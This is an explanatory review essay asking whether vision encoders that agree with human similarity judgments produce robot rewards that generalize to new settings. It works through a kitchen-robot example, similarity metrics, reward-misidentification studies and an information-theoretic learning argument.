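# Do Encoders That Agree with Human Judgments Give Rewards That Generalize as Intended?

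## Encoders, learned rewards and agreement with human judgments

A learned reward is a function, fitted to human feedback, that gives a numerical score to the behaviour of a robot or other agent. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent until its behaviour scores highly. Engineers use learned rewards for goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. When the agent perceives the world through a camera, the reward is usually computed from the output of an encoder, a neural network that maps each input to a list of numbers called features. The encoder is most often pretrained on a large, general collection of images.

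People can give only a little feedback, about particular objects in particular places. Many researchers expect a reward learned from this feedback to carry over to other places if its encoder represents things that people find similar as close together. Human agreement, which the literature calls representational alignment, is how closely an encoder's similarities match people's on the same items.

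*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical robot that cleans a kitchen countertop. Its owner is happy for it to push food scraps all at once but wants cups moved one at a time. Suppose she teaches it this by watching pairs of short videos of the robot in her kitchen and picking the better one each time. The robot then uses the learned reward to work out how to clean a friend's kitchen, where the counter is dark and the cups are different. Tian and colleagues ran their actual experiments in simulation, partly with a programmed user who preferred objects pushed together in a group, the opposite of the owner's preference for cups.

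### From camera image to behaviour

The encoder first turns a camera image *o* into a vector φ(*o*). In several experiments, Tian and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image network pretrained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and replaced its final layer with one that outputs 32 numbers. They tuned only that layer, then kept the whole encoder frozen while the robot learned to act.

The reward head is a small function that computes the reward from the features. The simplest kind multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) used a linear reward of this kind over features such as the distance from the robot's hand to nearby objects. Some systems have no trained head. For example, Tian and colleagues computed the reward from how closely the features of the robot's video match those of a video the user liked.

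The policy is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

The owner's choices enter through the reward head. A preference comparison is a person's choice of the better of two behaviours, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out how to train a reward from such choices at scale. They showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long. A person could prefer either clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them. The model behind the training, known as Bradley–Terry, turns rewards into probabilities of choice:

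P(clip A preferred to clip B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Here R_A is the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and R_B is the same sum for clip B. If the current reward gives 2 to a clip where the robot carries one cup and 1 to a clip where it shoves three, the model predicts that the owner will pick the single cup about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the weights to make the owner's actual choices as probable as possible. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments needed three to five seconds for an average comparison, and between half an hour and five hours for a whole task. Comparisons are quick to collect, but a few hundred from one kitchen leave much undetermined about other kitchens.

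### Where the reward can fail in another kitchen

A distribution shift is a difference between training and test conditions, such as new lighting, new objects, a new layout or a different robot arm. The best encoder can depend on the kind of shift. *Ego Guidance* (2026), a study of robot policies, tested seven shifts and found that no encoder was best under all of them. The pretrained vision encoder DINOv2 did best under sensor noise and rearranged objects, while another, Qwen-ViT, did best under changed lighting and background texture.

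In the new kitchen, the learned reward should match the intended reward, the one the owner would endorse both there and at home. Her comparisons do not determine the intended reward. Perhaps she wants cups moved singly because hers are thin porcelain. She would then happily let the robot move several of her friend's plastic tumblers at once, but would want wine glasses, which appeared in none of the videos, carried one by one. Amin and colleagues give a similar case, in which a user keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot may conclude that it should avoid laptops, when the user meant to keep liquids away from electronics. In simulation, the experimenter avoids this problem by writing down a reward function in advance, having a program answer the comparisons according to it, and treating the same function as the truth in every test condition. This makes errors easy to measure, but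 the simulated user is far more consistent than any person.

A learned reward can depart from the intended one at any stage, starting with the encoder. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) argue that a good representation should capture every aspect of the task that matters to the person and leave out aspects that do not. An encoder that represents the colour and position of cups but not how many are moving fails the first requirement, and no reward head can recover that information, however many comparisons the owner supplies. An encoder that includes a lot of irrelevant detail fails the second, because it gives the head many features that happen to correlate with the owner's choices at home.

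The head then learns one combination of features, though several may fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose the owner's counter is white, and a cluster of cups hides more of it than a single cup does. A head that rewards visible white surface would predict her choices well. In the friend's kitchen, with its dark counter and white cups, the same head could favour a robot that gathers all the cups in front of the camera.

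In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found this kind of error in a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. Nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward tracked the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. As a result, a spoon behind the patient's head scores better than one at the lips. Trained on more than 52,000 simulated comparisons, the reward predicted 97.6% of held-out ones correctly. Robots trained on it succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for robots trained on the true reward, yet the learned reward scored the less successful robots higher. High accuracy on new comparisons from the same setting is therefore weak evidence that a reward will work in other settings.

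The spoon case also shows that a robot can cause a distribution shift even when its environment stays the same. As a policy trains, it moves toward whatever earns a high reward, including states that no human compared. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this effect for a common training method that penalizes departures from a starting policy. The method in effect reweights the starting policy's behaviours by an exponential function of their reward, so behaviours that the reward overrates by a wide margin gain the most weight.

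The policy can also go wrong even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level and agents can learn to run right when the goal is to get the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. So if the robot shoves cups about in the friend's kitchen, its behaviour doesn't show which part of the system failed, and anyone who wants to judge the reward has to score it separately.

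### Measuring agreement with people

Sucholutsky and Griffiths, in *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, propose comparing any two agents by inferring the shape of each agent's representations, choosing a measure, and applying it across varied domains. In practice, researchers show both agents the same items and obtain a similarity for every pair. People rate how similar the two items are, and an encoder's similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between its vectors for them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

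Four photographs show a blue mug, a drinking glass, a plate and a blue sponge. The table gives invented similarities from people and from two encoders for each of the six pairs.

| Pair | People | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| mug, glass | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| mug, plate | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| glass, plate | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.39 |
| plate, sponge | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| glass, sponge | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
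| mug, sponge | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

Encoder A apparently gives colour a good deal of weight, since it puts the blue mug close to the blue sponge.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the two columns of numbers follow a straight line. To compute it, we subtract each column's average from its values, multiply the two differences for each pair, and add up the products over the six pairs. For people and encoder A, the sum is 0.165. We then divide by the square root of 0.415 × 0.175, where the two factors are the columns' sums of squared differences, and get 0.61. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

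Spearman correlation uses only the rank order. People rank mug and glass first and mug and sponge last, whereas encoder A ranks mug and sponge third. The squared differences in rank add up to 16, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 16 / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.54.

The remaining common measure uses similarity triplets, which are judgments of the form "item A is closer to B than to C". Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, count n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 distinct triplets for n items. Four photographs therefore give 12 triplets, and 120 photographs give 842,520, compared with 7,140 pairs. Triplet agreement is the share of triplets on which the encoder and people give the same answer. Encoder A matches people on 8 of the 12, or 67%, where random guessing would give 50%. Three of its four errors involve the mug and the sponge, and the fourth places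 the plate nearer to the glass than to the mug. Each triplet carries one bit of information, which is why Sucholutsky and Griffiths could use triplets to build a theory of learning from few examples.

The three measures disagree about encoder B. It ranks the pairs exactly as humans do, so its Spearman correlation is 1 and it matches all 12 triplets. But its values for all pairs except mug and glass fall in a narrow range, and its Pearson correlation is only 0.80. Only Pearson takes the sizes of the differences into account. Across 491 vision models, Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that Spearman and triplet agreement were practically interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.992, while Pearson and triplet agreement had a correlation of 0.824.

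Odd-one-out accuracy is a variant of the triplet measure. A person sees three images and picks the one least like the others; the encoder's pick is the image outside its most similar pair. Encoder A matches people on three of the four possible trios in the example. It errs on the mug, plate and sponge, where people pick the sponge and the encoder picks the plate. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used this measure on 1.46 million responses about photographs from THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 kinds of object. The set had grown to 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people by the time of *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024). The task doesn't require participants to interpret a rating scale in the same way, but they still disagree enough that the best attainable accuracy is about 67%, while guessing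 would yield 33%. An encoder at 60% is therefore much closer to the maximum than it would be if 100% were attainable.

All these scores depend on which items people judged and what they had in mind. Amin and colleagues point out that a paintbrush is similar to modelling clay for someone packing art supplies, but not for someone setting aside painting supplies. The owner's case is even harder because she may find two videos of the same cups on the same counter almost identical, yet strongly prefer the one in which the cups move one at a time. Similarity triplets record what she finds alike, while preference comparisons record what she finds better, and some methods mix the two. Tian and colleagues, for instance, collected triplets of videos but ranked them by a notion of similarity based on the user's reward. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also caution that the pooled ratings of a large group may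 not represent any one member, which matters here because the robot works for one owner.

### Predictive validity, and three separate questions

Predictive validity is how well a score measured beforehand predicts the outcome of interest in cases that weren't used to set up the score. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats it as part of criterion validity, which requires a score to correlate with some external criterion. For AI evaluations, the paper uses performance in real use as that criterion. For the cup robot, the score would be an encoder's agreement with people, and the outcome would be the quality of the reward in the friend's kitchen.

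A study in a neighbouring field carried out the whole procedure. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how training a language model to follow one value, such as honesty, changes its adherence to others. Before this training, they computed how similar the model's internal representations of each pair of values were. They then trained four base models on 49 values, one at a time, and tested each resulting model on a set of 66. The best similarity measures had a Spearman correlation of 0.45 with the observed spillover to other values, compared with 0.05 for similarity between written descriptions of the values. A symmetric measure of this kind could have reached at most about 0.89. The best measures therefore had some predictive validity but left much of the spillover unexplained. However, they compared values within a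 single model, and the study did not compare them with human similarity judgments.

Claims about encoders' agreement with human judgments mix up three questions. The first is whether encoders that agree more with people perform better. The second is whether raising a given encoder's agreement improves that encoder. The third is whether the improvement carries over to the reward trained on top of it and to the behaviour that reward produces.

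Sucholutsky and Griffiths examined the correlation in 491 vision models. They measured, among other things, few-shot learning, the ability to learn a new category from a handful of labelled examples. One test used a linear probe, a linear model trained on the frozen encoder's features. They also corrected for each model's ImageNet accuracy, because a generally better model might score well on everything. Such a correction cannot rule out every common cause. For example, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that models trained on larger and more varied data agree better with people, and such data could also help a model in ways unrelated to agreement.

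Modifying an encoder removes much of this doubt, because the modified version can be compared with the original. Muttenthaler and colleagues took a step in that direction by fitting a linear transformation of encoder features to human odd-one-out choices. The transformed features also agreed better with people on two other sets of judgments, but finding out whether the encoder has become more useful requires a test on some other task.

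Even a more useful encoder may not change the reward. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) notes that two systems can produce matching outputs from different representations, and different outputs from matching ones. In the example of the four photographs, changing encoder A's similarity for the mug and the sponge from 0.6 to the human value of 0.1 would raise its Pearson agreement from 0.61 to 0.91. But whether the robot then moves the friend's cups one at a time depends on whether the features represent how many cups are moving, and none of the six ratings tests that.

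## Three views on whether agreement with people helps

Researchers disagree about what an encoder needs for a reward learned on top of it to carry over to new situations. Some want the encoder to organize the world as most people do. Others think that only the features behind the particular user's preferences matter. A third group, who test robots under changed lighting or clutter, have come to favour properties that have little to do with human judgments, such as how cleanly an encoder separates objects from their background. An engineer setting up the kitchen robot would choose a different encoder and ask the owner for different things under each view.

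### People and machines that carve up the world alike

Sucholutsky and Griffiths imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist watching a twenty-first-century chemist demonstrate a reaction. Both know the materials well but represent them differently, so the alchemist would probably draw the wrong lesson. He lacks the right inductive bias, the expectations that lead a learner to choose one generalization when the examples fit several. Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that the two would struggle to explain their values to each other, and they see shared representations as a precursor to shared values.

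The kitchen owner is in the chemist's position. Her comparisons show her own mugs, and the robot has to extend them to other things. If its encoder places mugs near other drinking vessels, a preference about mugs will extend to her friend's glasses, as she would want. Encoder A, which gives colour too much weight, might extend it to a blue sponge. Sucholutsky and Griffiths formalized this intuition by proving that a learner who agrees more with the teacher needs fewer examples, provided that they already agree more than half the time. They also found that the encoders closest to people did best at recognizing familiar objects in paintings and sketches.

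They call agreement with people "often a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for learning from limited data and generalizing well. The BEiT family of models, for example, agreed very little with people and still learned well from a few examples. They also exclude problems where human representations don't help, such as protein folding, where an encoder should match physical laws instead. That exception hardly applies to the kitchen, because the owner is the authority on what she wants there.

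Bobu and colleagues make the argument for robots, after reviewing more than 100 papers on how robots learn representations. They start from the fact that neither the person nor the robot perceives the true state of the world. The person has observations from her eyes, and the robot has observations from cameras and joint sensors. Each condenses these into a representation, φ_H for the person and φ_R for the robot. When the person compares two behaviours, her reward depends on φ_H. The learning algorithm has only φ_R, so it looks for a reward over φ_R that explains her choices. If φ_R lacks something she responded to, the algorithm will attribute her choices to something else.

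Suppose a user prefers a long route that keeps a coffee mug upright to a short one that tips it, and the robot's features include the length of the route but not the angle of the mug. The only reward that fits her choice favors long routes. Her feedback is honest and consistent, but more of the same kind would only reinforce the error. Bobu and colleagues see the same weakness in imitation learning, where the robot copies a person's actions without learning a reward. The person's actions depend on φ_H, but the robot reproduces them as a function of φ_R.

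They expect a mismatch in most real settings. Raw camera images may contain everything the person cares about, but they contain so much else that learning a robust reward from them takes an impractical amount of human data. A hand-written list of features is compact, but nobody can list everything that users might care about. A network that learns its own features needs training data as varied as the situations it will meet. Bobu and colleagues therefore want researchers to work on the match between the two representations directly, and they define it as follows:

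alignment(φ_R, φ_H) = − min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(φ_R)

The sum is over situations, and o_R and o_H are the robot's and the person's observations of each. The matrix F translates the robot's features into the person's, and the squared error measures what the best translation fails to recover. Bobu and colleagues allow only linear translations because a complicated one would take many human labels to learn. The last term adds a small penalty λ for every feature the robot uses, which discourages features that only happen to correlate with the person's choices. They also want the robot to be able to explain itself. A good translation helps with this because the robot can use it to show the person how it has understood a scene.

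Bobu and colleagues cite three studies that measured something close to this error. In work by Mycal Tucker and colleagues, features trained on human task data together with self-supervised exercises matched the target representation up to 60% better than raw observations did. In a study by Bobu and other co-authors, people taught features one at a time, and rewards learned on those features had a third of the error of rewards learned from raw observations. The advantage disappeared when the taught features were noisy. The third study found that features trained on human judgments usually matched best, but did badly when there were too few judgments. These are small comparisons, and the researchers could compute the error only because they had specified the person's representation themselves. Bobu and colleagues also concede that they offer no practical way to optimize their formula.

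### Only what the reward depends on

Bobu and colleagues define φ_H as what a person attends to in a particular task, which is narrower than her general sense of what resembles what. Tian and colleagues take this narrower idea further. Roboticists usually adapt a pretrained encoder to a robot's job with a proxy task that needs no input from the user, such as predicting how a scene will change or matching moments in different videos that show the same stage of the job. An encoder trained on the stages of a job will represent progress well. But the user may also want the robot to stay away from her espresso machine, and a robot can make good progress while pushing a cup straight past it. In Tian and colleagues' simulations, a reward based on such an encoder gave high scores to behaviour that made progress but broke the user's rule.

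Tian and colleagues argue that the user's feedback should go into the encoder, and their method tunes it on the user's rankings of videos. When they built rewards on off-the-shelf encoders instead, the rewards had rank correlations of only −0.17 to 0.12 with a simulated user's intended reward. This is good evidence that broad pretraining isn't enough, but weaker evidence against relying on general agreement with people, because they did not measure how closely those encoders matched human similarity judgments.

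The time needed to collect feedback strengthens their case. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, report that collecting 200 preference rankings for one task on a real robot took about a day. They therefore use all the feedback for the encoder and compute the reward with a fixed formula. In one task, the user wants the robot to pick up a bag of chips by its edges so the chips stay whole. A robot that squeezes the middle also picks up the bag, and someone sorting photographs of snacks would have little reason to think about where a gripper should hold them.

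Amin and colleagues tested a related idea on a simulated robot arm and a real one. They had a language model infer the user's intent from pairs of demonstrations, and extended the learned reward to new situations that were similar in terms of that intent. These rewards performed better than rewards extended by visual or verbal similarity. Wider research on robot learning provides some support. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an earlier study in which frozen pretrained encoders separated high-reward from low-reward observations less well than the baseline encoders did. In the same study, agents whose internal model predicted reward more accurately coped better with unfamiliar conditions.

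### Eight scenes with a cup

An encoder's general agreement with people can be a poor guide to its usefulness for a reward, as a small example shows. Eight photographs each show a full or empty cup beside a plate or sponge that is round or square. Suppose that when people judge overall similarity, the squared distance between two scenes is the sum of 9 if the objects differ in category, 4 if they differ in shape, and 0.25 if only one cup is full. The table gives the squared distance from any one scene (the anchor) to each of the other seven, for people and for two encoders.

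| Difference from the anchor | People | Encoder that keeps category and shape | Encoder that keeps only fullness |
|---|---|---|---|
| fullness | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| shape | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| shape, fullness | 4.25 | 4 | 0.25 |
| category | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| category, fullness | 9.25 | 9 | 0.25 |
| category, shape | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| category, shape, fullness | 13.25 | 13 | 0.25 |

Seven scenes make 21 pairs, and each pair forms a triplet with the anchor. People's seven distances from the anchor all differ, so in every triplet they judge one scene closer. The encoder that keeps category and shape matches people on 18 triplets and ties on the other three, where the two scenes differ from each other only in fullness. If a tie counts as half right, its agreement with people is 93%. The encoder that keeps only fullness puts three scenes at distance 0 and four at 0.25, so it orders 3 × 4 = 12 triplets and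 ties on nine. It matches people on six of the 12, so its agreement is 50%, the same as guessing.

Suppose that the robot serves drinks and its owner wants the cup to be full. The encoder that keeps only fullness supports this reward perfectly with a single weight. The encoder that keeps category and shape produces the same vector for a scene and for its twin with an empty cup, so no reward head can tell the twins apart. Of the 16 possible pairs of a full-cup scene and an empty-cup scene, four are twins. On the other 12, every correct answer comes with an error on the pair where the full and empty cups are swapped. For example, a head that scores round plates higher than square sponges is right when the full cup is beside the plate and wrong when it is beside the sponge. This head gets six of the 12 right, and no other head can do better.

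An encoder that keeps all three attributes in the same proportions as people do, and so matches them on all 21 triplets, can still produce a bad reward. Suppose every comparison the owner sees sets a full cup beside a sponge against an empty cup beside a plate of the same shape. A linear head trained by gradient descent from zero gives each feature a weight proportional to how much it differed between the options. The category feature differs by 3 and the fullness feature by 0.5, the square roots of 9 and 0.25, so category accounts for 36 times as much of the learned preference as fullness. The robot will therefore choose an empty cup beside a sponge over a full one beside a plate. A few comparisons that changed only the cup would correct this, but someone has to know to include them.

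Those who favour general agreement can reasonably reply that people mostly state preferences about things they notice. An owner who cares about full cups will look at the cups. The 0.25 applies to people who compare photographs with no purpose in mind, and Bobu and colleagues and Tian and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people build representations around the task at hand. If the owner judged the scenes while waiting for a drink, fullness might add 16 to the squared distance. The encoder that keeps only fullness would then be right on all 12 triplets that it orders, while the encoder that keeps category and shape would get 12 right and six wrong, with three ties. If this reply is right, preferences about things people barely notice, like fullness at 0.25, should be rare. The reply works less well for the bag of chips, where the preference concerns how the robot acts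 and not what is in the picture. Accepting it also means accepting that similarity depends on purpose, so a score from judgments made without a purpose may favour the wrong encoder.

### What the robot can pick out of the scene

The arithmetic of the eight scenes assumes that an encoder reads each attribute correctly. If dim light makes it misread one cup in five, a reward for full cups will be wrong about one cup in five, whatever the encoder's triplet score. Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) studied failures of this kind in *What Makes Pre-trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* Engineers usually have to train policies on top of an encoder and run them in many environments to judge it. Burns and colleagues wanted a score computed from the encoder alone that would predict how well the policies cope with new lighting, new textures and stray objects.

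Several plausible predictors of generalization failed. Encoders trained on first-person videos of people handling objects, which ought to resemble a robot's view more than web photographs do, generalized no better than encoders trained on ordinary image collections. Resemblance to people was also an unreliable predictor. People recognize objects mainly by shape rather than texture, and a similar shape bias accompanies robustness in older convolutional networks. But among vision transformers, newer networks that process an image as a set of patches, shape bias was a poor predictor of success. The ability of the transformer's attention to pick out objects from the background was a much better predictor.

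In one of Burns and colleagues' examples, a sugar box placed in the scene as a distraction drew an encoder's attention. A robot policy that relies on such features may reach for the wrong place, even if the encoder sensibly groups sugar boxes with other groceries. Burns and colleagues' score also requires no human similarity judgments or further training. *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) explores the same idea by comparing encoders that represent objects separately with encoders that summarize the whole image or describe it patch by patch.

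*Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) suggests that properties of the encoder matter but that no single one is enough. No encoder in its comparison was best in every setting. Large general models such as DINOv2 did poorly in a simulator with cartoonish images, while R3M, an encoder made for robotics, did well in a simulator that imitates real rooms. A broader measure of how much of the environment's structure an encoder captures correlated strongly with policy performance, even when training adjusted the encoder along with the policy.

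Burns and colleagues tested policies that imitate demonstrations, not learned rewards, and did not compare their score with human similarity judgments. They mention an earlier study in which plain accuracy on ImageNet predicted how well robots imitated when they learned through a visual reward. The property that makes a policy robust may therefore differ from the one that makes a reward generalize.

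### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about whether agreement with people causes better generalization or only accompanies it. The correlations that Sucholutsky and Griffiths found across existing models cannot settle this, and the comparison of 15 encoders by Burns and colleagues has the same problem. Two of those encoders, MoCo v3 and DINO, held up well under visual change, but they had trained on more heavily altered images than some of the others. This could have produced both their clean separation of objects and their robustness. Tian and colleagues did intervene, by retraining the last layer of a single encoder. But the rankings they used contained information about the reward itself, so the improvement they saw is not evidence that agreement on unrelated matters would help.

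The views also differ on whether agreement should be general or specific to a task, and the formula of Bobu and colleagues ranks the two encoders in opposite orders depending on which kind of representation φ_H is. In the eight scenes, let φ_H be people's general representation, centred on zero. The encoder that keeps category and shape leaves an error of 0.5, summed over the scenes, and the encoder that keeps only fullness leaves 26. If φ_H contains only what the drinks task requires, the encoder that keeps only fullness leaves no error, and the other still leaves 0.5. Researchers can measure general agreement once, with hundreds of thousands of pooled judgments, and reuse the encoder for any number of owners. Task-specific agreement requires judgments from the particular owner about the particular task, and she may have patience for only a few dozen comparisons.

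The remaining question is whether any gain survives a distribution shift, but the three camps have mostly studied different shifts. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that their agreement score predicted few-shot learning less well on pictures of clothing than on ordinary photographs, and less well still on handwritten digits. Burns and colleagues changed the scene's appearance but kept the task the same. No encoder in *Ego Guidance* was best under every shift, but five of the six did better overall than the one designed to reconstruct images. An encoder tuned to one person's feedback may, like a reward head, learn to rely on incidental features of her kitchen.

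Which view fits best may depend on how the friend's kitchen differs from the owner's. If the only difference is a dim lamp, the owner's preferences and the kinds of object stay the same, so an encoder that still finds the cups may be all the robot needs. If the light is the same but the friend owns wine glasses, the encoder has to represent how similar they are to the mugs, and a human-like sense of similarity should help. That sense of similarity could also mislead the robot if the owner's rule was really about breakage, since people may well group a wine glass with a plastic tumbler.

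## The argument that shared representations reduce the data needed

The case for general agreement with people rests partly on a theorem that Sucholutsky and Griffiths prove using a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Both have seen the same *n* objects, and each has formed a representation of them. Alice then sees a new object that Bob cannot see. She uses her own representation to answer yes-or-no triplet questions about it, such as "is it closer to the mug than to the plate?" Bob has to work out where the new object lies relative to the *n* objects they both know. In the kitchen example, Alice is the owner, Bob is the robot with its encoder, and the new object might be her friend's wine glass.

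### What a shared space saves

Each answer rules out part of Bob's space. If the new object is closer to the mug than to the plate, it lies on the mug's side of the plane halfway between them. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, calculated how many such answers are needed to rank all the known objects by distance from the new one. A hundred objects have 100! possible orders, and singling out one takes at least 525 answers. But in a three-dimensional space, most of those orders cannot occur. If two mugs lie side by side, for example, no point is close to one and far from the other. About 19 billion orders remain, and singling out one takes at least 35 answers.

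The number of possible orders in *d* dimensions grows roughly as n^(2d), so the minimum number of answers needed grows as d log n. Jamieson and Nowak gave an algorithm that chooses each question based on earlier answers and, on average, comes within a constant factor of this minimum. In their simulations with 100 objects, it never used more than twice the minimum.

### Flipped answers

Sucholutsky and Griffiths take d log n as the rate when Bob's representation matches Alice's on every triplet. When the two differ, some of her answers will be wrong for him. Let *e* be the probability that a randomly drawn triplet comes out differently in the two representations, which is 1 minus their triplet agreement. Sucholutsky and Griffiths treat Alice's answers as bits sent down a line that reverses each one with probability *e*. Information theorists call this a binary symmetric channel. Its capacity,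 the most information that each bit can reliably carry, is

C = 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

H(e) is the uncertainty about whether a given answer has flipped. At *e* = 0.1 it is 0.469 bits, which leaves 0.531 bits per answer, so Bob needs at least 1/0.531 ≈ 1.9 times as many answers as he would without flips. The table gives this multiplier for other values of *e*. The last column applies if Bob always assumes that most of the answers are right.

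| Flip probability e | Triplet agreement | Capacity C | Multiplier 1/C, if Bob knows whether most answers are flipped | Multiplier, if Bob assumes most are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.531 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.119 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.029 | 34 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | no limit | no limit |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.119 | 8.4 | no limit |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.531 | 1.9 | no limit |

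Encoder A, which matched people on 8 of the 12 triplets from the four photographs, has e = 1/3 and a multiplier of about 12. At e = 0.4, the number of answers needed for a hundred objects rises from 35 to about 1,200, more than twice the 525 needed to order them without a shared space.

Capacity is the same at *e* and at 1 − *e*, and it falls to zero at 0.5, so of two students, the one whose *e* is farther from 0.5 needs fewer answers. A plot of the ability to learn from few examples against agreement with people should therefore form a U with its lowest point at 50% agreement, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths report a U across their 491 vision models. The left side of the U is surprising because it implies that an encoder at 30% agreement would need fewer examples than one at 60%, and that raising an encoder's agreement from 30% to 50% would make it need more.

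The steep rise near e = 0.5 doesn't depend on the capacity formula. Jamieson and Nowak analysed the simpler method of asking each question several times and taking the majority answer. The number of repetitions needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.6 at e = 0.1, 6.3 at 0.3 and 25 at 0.4.

### Below 50% agreement

The left-hand arm exists only if Bob knows that most of the answers are wrong for him and reverses them all, as Sucholutsky and Griffiths state. *Mismatch Capacity under Stochastic Decoding* (Molina and Guillén i Fàbregas, 2026) restates a known result that applies here. A receiver that picks the most likely message under an assumed flip rate keeps the full capacity as long as the assumed rate is on the same side of 0.5 as the true rate, even if it is otherwise far off. If the assumed rate is on the other side, the receiver gets no information, which explains the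 last column of the table.

Bob could check whether most answers are flipped by asking a few test questions about objects that both players know. If 70% of the answers are flipped, eleven such questions would show a majority of flips 92% of the time. But engineers who fit a linear probe to a few labels don't usually run such a test.

It is also unclear how an encoder would reach the left-hand arm of the U. An encoder unrelated to human judgment agrees with people on half of all triplets, which puts it at the bottom of the U. To agree much less often, it would have to reverse people's judgments systematically. With the four photographs, it would put the mug closest to the sponge and farthest from the drinking glass. This becomes geometrically awkward with more objects. Ten near-identical mugs would each have to lie farther from the other nine than from anything else in the kitchen, which is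 hard to arrange in a space of few dimensions. The theorem may therefore not explain why an encoder such as BEiT agrees little with people and still learns well.

Later teaching experiments from the same research group show only the right-hand arm. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) had a simulated teacher label one example per category on a grid of items, and a student used those labels to classify the rest. They lowered the agreement between teacher and student by swapping items on the grid, and separately made the teacher mislabel some items. For a given teacher error rate, simulated students did better when agreement was higher, unless the error rate was very high. The pattern was broadly the same for 480 human students, though less clear at high agreement. Students did about as well with a faultless teacher whose agreement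 score was 0.3 as with one who mislabelled 40% of the items but scored 0.8. Random swaps can make two grids unrelated but will hardly ever make one the reverse of the other, so agreement in these experiments probably never fell low enough for a left-hand arm to appear.

### From yes-or-no answers to labelled examples

The theorem gives the minimum number of answers each student could need, up to an unknown constant. A student with a lower minimum won't necessarily learn from fewer examples in practice. Bob can approach the channel's capacity only if Alice sends long messages that spread each useful bit over many transmitted bits. A person who labels five photographs of wine glasses sends a short message without this encoding. The multipliers in the table are therefore a better guide to how the encoders rank than to the number of examples each will need.

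The channel also flips each bit independently, whereas two fixed representations disagree about the same triplets every time. Three of encoder A's four errors, for instance, involve the mug and the sponge. Jamieson and Nowak call such errors persistent and show that no method can guarantee the exact order when they occur, because repeating a question brings the same wrong answer. An approximate order is still possible, since several different questions can bear on the same comparison. On human similarity judgments of 100 sounds, their method used under a fifth of the comparisons, and the orders it inferred contradicted 29% of people's judgments. A three-dimensional map fitted to all the judgments contradicted 21%, so the assumption that human similarity fits into a small space was only roughly right. A cleverer Bob could also make use of regular errors, for example by noticing that Alice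 ignores colour and correcting for it.

The figure of 35 answers assumes well-chosen questions. Sucholutsky and Griffiths took their rate from a related paper by Jamieson and Nowak. *Some theory for ordinal embedding* (2015) points out that this paper also selects triplets one at a time. If the questions are chosen at random, asking half of the 4,950 possible comparisons among a hundred objects would determine their exact order at most about one time in eight. An approximate answer needs far fewer comparisons. According to *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (2016), about d·n·log n randomly chosen comparisons are enough for an approximate map of all *n* points, or d log n per object, the same rate as for well-chosen questions.

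People who teach a robot or a classifier usually give labels, so the theory needs a way to convert labels into triplets. Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, provide one by assuming that each category has a single centre. Labelling a photograph "mug" then means that it is closer to the mug centre than to any other centre, and that the mug centre is closer to it than to any photograph with a different label. With one labelled photograph for each of ten kinds of kitchenware, their formula gives 180 of the 3,420 possible triplets among the ten photographs and ten centres. If the person instead rated how close each photograph was to each of the ten kinds, the formula would give 900.

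The 180 triplets carry far fewer than 180 bits. A choice among ten categories carries at most 3.3 bits, so ten labels carry at most 33, and much of the information in the triplets is repeated. Sucholutsky, Battleday and their co-authors also treat errors differently from the theorem. They keep a fraction 1 − e of the triplets, so a student loses 30% of the information at e = 0.3 and still has half at e = 0.5, and the result is not U-shaped. This would be correct if the student could tell which triplets were wrong. Bob cannot, and the capacity formula accounts for that, so he loses 88% at e = 0.3.

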